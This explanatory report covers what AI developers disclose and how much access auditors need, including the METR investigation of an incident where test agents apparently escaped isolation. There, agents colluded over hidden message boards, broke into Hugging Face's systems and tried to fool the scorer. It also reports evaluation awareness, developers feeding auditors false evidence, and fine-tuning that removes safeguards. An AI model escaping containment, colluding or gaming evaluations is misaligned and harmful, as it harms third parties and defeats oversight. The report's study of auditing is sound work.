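# Disclosing how AI models are trained, and their weights: what helps auditors and what helps people game the tests

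## What can be disclosed about an AI model, and who might game what?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer, usually a company, sets the weights by training the model on enormous quantities of text, which adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. The developer can publish its training data, its methods, the weights and the tests it used to judge the model, show them only to selected people, or keep them secret.

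Disclosure lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but it can also make those checks unreliable. A developer that has the test questions in advance can train a model to answer those particular questions, and the score then overstates what the model can do. How serious this problem is depends on what becomes public and who reads it, so this section starts by listing what can be disclosed.

### One model from raw data to release

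Few models come with enough records for an outsider to follow them through every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models that do. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, released the Olmo 3 models with their weights, data, code and training logs. The larger size has 32 billion weights.

The team first collected web text, academic papers and other documents, then removed duplicates and cleaned the rest. This left a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), from which the team drew a mix of about 6 trillion for the main training run. The difference matters to anyone checking the model later, because the model learned from the mix, including any documents the team chose to repeat, and not from everything available in the pool. This stage also produces the filtering code, which a reader can use to work out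 what the team removed.

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in this text while an algorithm adjusts the weights. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more of selected material for maths, code and general knowledge, and finally on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The team saved logs of the run and checkpoints (copies of the weights at intermediate points). These stages took about 47 of the roughly 56 days between the start of training and the final evaluation.

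Fine-tuning turns the base model into something people can use. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step first learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked examples, many written by other AI models. It then learned from 200,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a procedure called a verifier scores each answer, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The maths verifier compares the answer with a reference solution, and the code verifier runs the program against test cases. For instructions with several constraints, the model scores 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. For open-ended chat, a second language model gives a score between 0 and 1. Of everything in the process, these reward rules come closest to a written statement of what the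 developer wanted. Fine-tuning leaves behind these rules, the worked examples, the answer pairs, the settings and a new set of weights.

Testing is the next stage, though in practice it runs alongside training. The Olmo team used a suite of mostly public tests of maths, coding, knowledge and safety. It also searched its fine-tuning data for the test questions, and filtered out matches where at least half of a question's eight-token runs appeared in the training text. This stage leaves behind the questions, the reference answers, the scoring code, the scores and the tools for the overlap search. Safety testing of commercial models can leave more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions government bodies in Britain and the United States that tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed.

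Deployment means putting the model to use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The system may include filters that block harmful requests or answers. The developer either lets people download the weights or keeps them on servers it controls and offers access to the model. Either way, whoever runs the system ends up with usage logs, filter settings and reports of problems.

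### Four things to disclose

Apart from the deployment records, which matter most to people investigating an incident, all of this sorts into four things that a developer or a tester can disclose:

- Training data and procedure: the data mix, the filtering code, the fine-tuning examples, the reward rules and the settings. With these a reader can see how the model came about and, given enough computing power, try to rebuild it.
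- Weights. Whoever holds them, with code to run them, can run the model and alter it.
- Evaluation criteria: what a test measures and the rule for passing it.
- Test items: the individual questions or tasks.

People often use the word "test" to mean both the criteria and the items. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) divides a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, into inputs, desired outputs and a scoring method. The inputs and desired outputs are test items, and the scoring method belongs to the criterion. One of the paper's examples is IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions. An item might ask for a riddle about hospitals without any punctuation, and a simple text search can check whether the model complied. A tester could announce the criterion (meet every stated constraint) and keep the riddle prompt private.

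Training procedure and evaluation criteria can overlap, as they do for Olmo 3. Some of the constraints in its reinforcement-learning prompts come from IFEval, a test on which the team also reports a score. Such practice may well teach a model to follow instructions in general, but anyone comparing that score with another model's would want to know about the overlap, and can know only because the team published its training procedure.

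### Openness and transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes openness from transparency, two words that many people use interchangeably. Openness means that the public can get at least a model's weights, while transparency means that the public can get information. A company can have either without much of the other. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, kept its main model's weights private and still ranked near the top of the index, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download theirs and ranked in the bottom half.

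The confusion arises because companies often describe a release as "open" when they have shared only the weights, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. Such a release is more precisely called an open-weight model. A fully open model, such as Olmo 3, also comes with its training data, code and training records. The difference is large in practice because the weights are several billion numbers, with no readable account of how the developer arrived at them.

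### Audits and access

An audit is an outside check of claims about a model or its developer against evidence. Brundage and colleagues want audits of the most capable models to go further than verifying specific claims, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Auditors would also evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, and they would have deep access to non-public information.

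What an auditor can find depends on their access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe types of access using some terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor fine-tune the model and see its weights and internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. There are many levels of grey-box access between these two. For instance, an auditor might see the probabilities behind each word but not the weights. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documents and internal test results.

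Someone can have white-box access without outside-the-box access, or the reverse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access but may have no outside-the-box access, while a regulator could read every internal document without having access to the weights. Other papers categorize access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure but typically not the data, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses a single scale on which access to the model and information about it increase together. An audit report that mentions "white-box access" is therefore hard to interpret unless it lists what the auditors saw. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems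 in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often work with black-box access, while a developer's internal teams may see everything.

### Gaming and Goodhart's law

Gaming means raising a measured score without improving the quality that the score stands for. The general principle is Goodhart's law. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later restated the idea as the now familiar rule that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

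A teacher who knows that a school maths exam will cover quadratic equations can teach them, and marks go up because the pupils have learned some algebra. If the teacher has seen the exam questions, they can drill the answers instead, and marks go up at least as much while the pupils learn next to nothing. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists teaching to the test, coaching and the exposure of test questions among the problems that designers of human tests have long recognised.

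In this example, the syllabus corresponds to an evaluation criterion and the exam paper to the test items. Leaking the exam paper does more damage, but publishing the syllabus can also do harm, because a teacher may drop whatever it leaves out. How much that matters depends on how well the syllabus covers the subject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the related point that evaluators who confuse a metric (the formula that turns performance into a number) with the criterion it stands in for can no longer ask whether the metric was any good.

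Developers gather training text from the internet, which contains published tests. Test items, or close copies of them, can therefore end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it inflates scores whether or not the developer intended it.

### Who might game what

Developers have the most obvious reasons to game tests of their models, but the people a model judges also have reasons to game it, and the model itself may behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The table lists four cases, with the disclosures that would make each kind of gaming easier and those that would help others catch it.

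| Who games what | What would make it easier | What would help others catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains towards a known test to raise the model's score | Test items above all; evaluation criteria to a lesser degree | Training data and procedure, which outsiders can search for test items and close copies |
| A model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which distorts the result | Test items and criteria, if they find their way into training data | Weights, which let auditors examine activations and fine-tune the model; training data, which may contain accounts of the test |
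| A person judged by a model, such as a job applicant, shapes the input to get a better verdict | Weights, which allow endless private trial runs; training procedure, if the reward rules show what scores well | Weights, in part: outsiders can look for wording that sways the model, but none of the four reveals whether the applicant told the truth |
| A developer feeds an auditor false evidence to get a clean report | Evaluation criteria and test items, which tell the developer what to fake | Weights, and training data and procedure, provided the auditor can confirm that they are the real ones |

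Disclosures of test items and criteria fall mostly in the middle column, and disclosures about how the developer made the model fall mostly in the right column. The job applicant is an exception because the model is the examiner, so its weights are in effect the marking scheme. Researchers have written extensively about how people respond once such a scheme is public, a subject that *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) calls strategic classification. Some of these responses, such as paying off a debt before applying for a loan, are real improvements rather than gaming.

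The proviso about false evidence is hard to meet. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer that knows an auditor's black-box tests can adjust the model's output on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The developer might also give the auditor a different model from the one its customers use. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

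### Two other reasons for secrecy

Developers who keep things secret often have reasons that have nothing to do with gaming, and the reasons justify different secrets.

One reason companies withhold this information is trade secrecy. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that has spent that much does not want a rival to copy its data selection or reward rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that deeper access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, so this worry grows with the quality of the audit. Still, trade secrecy is a much stronger reason to keep training data, procedure and weights from competitors than from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, since companies already show financial auditors their accounts on such terms. Wan and colleagues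 observe that copyright litigation also discourages developers from describing their training data, a motive companies are less likely to advertise.

The other concern is misuse. A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune that safeguard away, and Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights after release. Removing safeguards differs from gaming a test because it raises no score; the danger is what the altered model will help someone do. That danger can justify withholding a dangerous model's weights from the public, along with some details of safety testing, such as the scenarios for chemical or biological attacks that companies already hold back. It gives little reason to deny access to a vetted auditor working on a secure machine.

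Concern about gaming, by contrast, is a reason for testers to keep test items secret from the party being tested, which is usually the developer. Testers have to keep the items from the public only because developers can read anything that is public, and the programs that gather their training data can collect it. The concern doesn't cover everything a developer might like to hide. A company that cited gaming as its reason for withholding training data from auditors would have to explain how the disclosure could raise anyone's test score.

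Sometimes there are two reasons to keep the same thing secret. A set of questions that measures whether a model can help make a biological weapon must be kept from the developer, who could train the model towards it, and perhaps from everyone else, if the questions themselves reveal dangerous information.

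## What do developers disclose now, to the public and to outside evaluators?

Few companies publish nearly as much as the Olmo team did. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities compile, scores companies on how much they publish. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points out of 100. These companies now show a handful of outside evaluators some of what they keep from the public, usually on terms that give the company a say in what the evaluators can publish.

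### What companies tell the public

The index has 100 indicators, and a company earns a point for each one it satisfies. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what counts and an example of an answer that would earn the point. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power. For each way of acquiring data, for instance, one indicator covers whether the company names its top five sources. The other 66 cover the model itself, its release and what happens once people use it.

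Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them. Seven wrote their own transparency reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the team gathered the information itself, using AI agents to search for documents and checking the results by hand.

IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's three editions, and Writer and AI21 Labs came next. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral came below them, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14 each.

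The average fell from 58 in 2024, but part of the fall reflects changes in method rather than less disclosure. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, the team rewrote the indicators for this edition and made several harder to satisfy. The team also scored four companies for the first time (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney), and all four did badly. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49.

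Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and no longer does. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, and stricter marking probably doesn't explain all of that. Mistral's drop may also partly reflect its decision to stop submitting its own report, since companies that write their own tend to score higher. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the team approached them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

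Publishing weights does little to raise a company's score in the index. The five open-weight developers outscore the eight closed ones on average, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30, while the published figures imply an average of about 35 for the closed developers. DeepSeek publishes its weights but discloses less than IBM does about its model's origins.

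Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. Six companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

The most important gap for anyone worried about gaming is that no company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores. Readers therefore can't tell how much of a high score on a public test reflects contamination. Developers can do better. The fully open Olmo 3 release, which the index does not cover, includes both the training data and the tools for finding test questions in it, so outsiders can repeat the search or run a stricter one.

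A company that doesn't want to publish its data could still run such a search privately and publish the overlap rate for each test. This would reveal very little to rivals. Outsiders currently have no overlap rates, so even ones they had to take on trust would be an improvement.

The index's criteria are public, so a company could set out to raise its score. That is mostly a good thing, because companies earn points by disclosing information. When the team first asked companies for reports, in 2024, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But a high score is weak evidence that a company's practices are good, because a developer can earn a point by clearly describing a poor safety test.

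### What the law requires

Wan and colleagues expect no improvement from market forces on many of these topics, so any improvement would have to come from legislation. Several disclosure laws now apply to AI developers, and they differ mainly in who can read which information.

The European Union's AI Act covers the most ground. Since August 2025 it has required companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market to disclose three things to three audiences:

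- The public gets a summary of the content used in training. The European Commission's template for it covers the main datasets and the web domains from which the developer took the most text.
- Regulators get technical documentation on request, including how the developer trained and tested the model.
- Companies that build products on the model get enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.

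Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the second and third duties. They must still publish the summary, which makes sense because weights reveal little about the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

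California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their rough size, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

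Neither summary would let an outsider check for contamination, because checking requires the training text itself, or at least a tool for searching it, not just a list of web domains.

California's other law, SB 53, covers safety and also took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take the most computing power to train. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and the office also receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. A company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details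 from the public documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that the law will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

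None of these laws requires a developer to publish its weights, its reward rules or the questions in its safety tests. The public disclosures they do require would give little help to anyone trying to raise a test score, so a company could hardly object that they enable gaming. xAI objected on grounds of trade secrecy instead.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Over the past year the leading developers have begun to show outside evaluators things they won't publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has done much of this evaluation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. These are the text a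 model writes while working out an answer, and companies often keep them from customers.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company. Its first choice was Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. No agreed standards for such evaluations existed at the time. OpenAI backed independent evaluation within days and plans to let outside groups test its models during training.

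Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

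Anthropic says it chose this over publication because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Neither reason applies strongly to an evaluator that can keep information confidential, and METR has put some effort into doing so. METR (2026) describes its confidentiality practices, which include six levels of sensitivity. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

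Outside experts want more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, as EconoTimes recounts. Brundage and colleagues ask for protections of the evaluators' independence:

- public disclosure of financial ties between evaluator and company;
- standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient evaluator;
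- a waiting period before people move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction;
- ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Anthropic accepts part of this, saying that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR's payment policy is stricter than the arrangement with Accenture, because METR takes no payment from developers for these assessments, although it accepts free use of their models.

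Evaluators also review what the companies write about themselves. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covers catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. Alongside it, METR published an updated version of the review that reflects changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An appendix to each version explains how METR carried out the review and how the two versions differ.

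### Who decides what evaluators can publish?

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

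The companies said they were worried about trade secrets. An evaluator who spends months inside one developer learns things a rival would like to know, and might go to work for that rival next. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The second measure would make it harder to compare developers. METR could compare four companies in early 2026 because it had access to all of them during the same month.

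*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least October 5, and that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

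Approving a report and removing details from it are more alike than they sound. Another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, both a competitor and a regulator would want to know how many researchers a model replaces or how quickly it improves its successor.

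On November 5, METR published the first results of its work inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

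That reason has some merit, because publishing a way to make AI research much faster would help every competitor, including careless ones. But by METR's account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on METR's judgement, which nobody outside the two organisations can check against the evidence.

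METR's contract limits the harm from redactions by letting METR say that a company has made them and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is far better than a report that leaves out inconvenient parts without saying so. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

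A companion piece published the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), draws on a private version of Anthropic's August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and it was able to publish this finding, which a company might prefer to leave out.

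### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Outsiders' jobs include evaluating a company's claims about risk and working out what happened after an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off certain safeguards to measure what the agents could really do.

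OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their account in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

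The terms of the investigation are as instructive as its findings. On July 29 METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
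7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Everything else was out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the company's own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators also didn't look into how the behaviour arose during training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

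OpenAI also chose the period, June 26 to July 13. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. OpenAI's technical report discusses both, but METR did not see the report before publication and did not try to confirm it, so the public has only OpenAI's account of these matters.

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site, working from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. By the last visit, it had also supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped somewhat, so the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in all, complete with raw chains of thought.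 They also had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

METR says the extra visits changed its report considerably. If the investigation had ended on schedule, METR would have relied on a sample selected by the company it was investigating. With the larger set, it could check for gaps by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. The investigators concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it because many were incomplete.

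The investigators had to accept other things on trust. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, an internal research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and ended its own researchers' access too.

The three investigators also had far more text than they could read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The model was not a neutral reader, since copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes, once leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR found no sign that it had lied but could not rule it out. More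 time would have helped, as would a capable model from another company, if OpenAI had been willing to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's public report. The private report had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to thirty, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context on how it had trained and used the internal model. METR states that nothing else important to its conclusions is missing.

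These cuts seem tolerable for understanding what the agents did, but they matter more for understanding why. An explanation would probably have to start with the model's training, particularly what the reward rules encouraged. Because of the scope and the redactions, the public learned very little about that training, though it learned a great deal about the agents' conduct.

METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with developers, and that its staff knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The staff write that this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redactions, and that they stand by their conclusions. There is no reason to doubt them, but an investigator who needs the company's permission to return is in a weaker position than one with a legal right of entry.

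### Levels of assurance

The phrase "independent evaluation" can therefore mean anything from an afternoon testing a chatbot to months of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which are meant to show how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

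| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of existing practice, with considerable reliance on the company's information | Recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
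| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic in October probably comes closest to the second level because METR had employee-like access, although the work covered one kind of risk and not the whole company. The Hugging Face investigation is harder to place because the investigators had unusually deep access to raw transcripts, but OpenAI set the dates, and they could not rule out deception about data they never saw. Reaching the top level would require a way to prove that records are complete and genuine, which is partly a technical problem.

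Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each audit remains valid. METR's assessment of Anthropic's models as of July 15 appeared on November 5, almost four months later. It was still useful as a check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it was a poor guide to the risk from the models the company was running by then.

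Brundage and colleagues suggest handling redactions by giving different readers different versions of a report. The public would get a summary or a redacted text, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. For the disputed cuts in METR's October assessment, the regulator is the most important reader, because Anthropic already knows what it removed and its competitors shouldn't find out. An official with the unredacted report could judge whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether each cut protects a real secret, without publishing the removed material.

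## What does each level of access let an auditor find?

The current debate about auditors' access began in early 2024, when Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. At the time, outside auditors of the leading commercial models could do little more than send prompts and read the replies, and some companies preferred this. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act, Google had claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

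Such testing can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. If an auditor sends ten thousand prompts and one reply contains a recipe for poison, the auditor has found a flaw, but even if all ten thousand replies are harmless, the next prompt might still produce a harmful one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as a minimum because outputs are concrete evidence about the system itself, auditors can test situations that haven't come up yet, and the same methods work on any kind of model. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since both leave open how much more access an auditor needs for a particular job. Researchers have since begun to measure this, and it depends heavily on what the auditor is trying to find out.

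### What each level adds

With outputs alone, an auditor can run standard tests and write prompts designed to make the model misbehave. The auditor can also ask the model to explain its answers, but Casper and colleagues warn that such explanations tend not to match how the model reached those answers. An auditor who sees only the finished system also can't tell its parts apart. If a request for bomb-making instructions gets a refusal, it may have come from the model or from a separate filter, which matters if someone later finds a way around the filter. A developer can fix this without revealing any internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends letting evaluators query a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with the filters off.

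The next level of access is to output probabilities. Before it produces each word, a language model calculates how likely every possible next word is. Two models may both answer "no" to a question, one with 99% probability and the other with 51%. With the probabilities, an auditor can see this difference at once instead of having to ask the question many times. They also help auditors search for prompts that defeat safeguards, because the auditor can see when a change of wording makes a harmful reply slightly more likely. Companies have some reason to be careful about sharing them, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

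With white-box access, an auditor can calculate attacks instead of guessing them, using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Prompts found this way often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Black-box auditors can partly make up for lacking gradients by computing an attack on an open-weight model and trying it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues say this method has produced some of the most effective attacks on commercial models.

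An auditor can also read a model's activations, usually by training a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from them. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. A black-box auditor could only show that the model doesn't do this by collecting examples of fair replies. If no probe could tell from the activations whether the user is liberal or conservative, that would be much better evidence, because a model that doesn't represent the user's politics can't pander to them. It still wouldn't be proof, since a better probe might succeed.

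Fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards, sometimes with only a few new examples, and bring out harmful knowledge that the model picked up from the internet. An auditor who fine-tunes a model in this way learns what it could be made to do by someone who steals the weights, or by anyone who downloads them if the model is open-weight.

Outside-the-box access adds information that isn't in the model. If an auditor learns that the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one narrow group, the auditor knows which biases to look for. Internal test results help the auditor avoid repeating the developer's work. Auditors can also find harmful content in the training data itself. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used public datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

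### How much is more access worth?

These arguments cover what an auditor could do with each kind of access, but not how much better the audit would be or whether the auditor could get the same result another way. Goyal, Cen and Ho set out to measure this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 25, 2026).

In their experiments a probe plays the part of the auditor. The researchers trained probes to answer an audit question for which they already knew the right answer, and varied three things independently:

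- access, from the model's final output, through its output probabilities or raw scores, to its hidden layers (the successive stages of calculation that produce activations), starting from the layer nearest the output;
- data, meaning the number of queries the auditor could make;
- computing power, which they measured by the size of the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times. If an auditor with many queries and little access does as well as one with few queries and a lot of access, then queries and access can substitute for each other in that audit, and a company that refuses one could offer the other.

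The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model gives one group an average repayment probability of 0.60 and another group 0.45, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, used most of them to train the probes, and tested the probes on classifiers held out from training.

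Seeing the hidden layers made little difference, reducing the average error of the estimated fairness gap by 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was reasonably large. One would expect this because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to get good averages. But an average gap is a narrow measure of fairness, and a model with a small gap may still use objectionable reasoning in individual cases.

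In the second task, the developer cheats. For example, the auditor might submit a loan applicant whom the model would reject. The developer finds a very similar applicant whom the model accepts and returns that applicant's result instead. The probe has to detect whether the response belongs to the applicant the auditor submitted.

The researchers scored this task using AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

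Probes that saw only the final predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries, because an "accept" on its own looks the same whether or not it belongs to the right applicant. On average, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer helps because it still carries information about the input that later layers have lost. Together, these gains raise the average score to about 0.69. That is far from reliable, but the average includes auditors with very few queries.

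In this experiment, more queries couldn't make up for a lack of access. But the experiment covers an auditor who receives activations from the developer. An auditor who holds the weights can more simply run the model on the applicant and compare the answers. The hard part is then confirming that the developer actually uses those weights.

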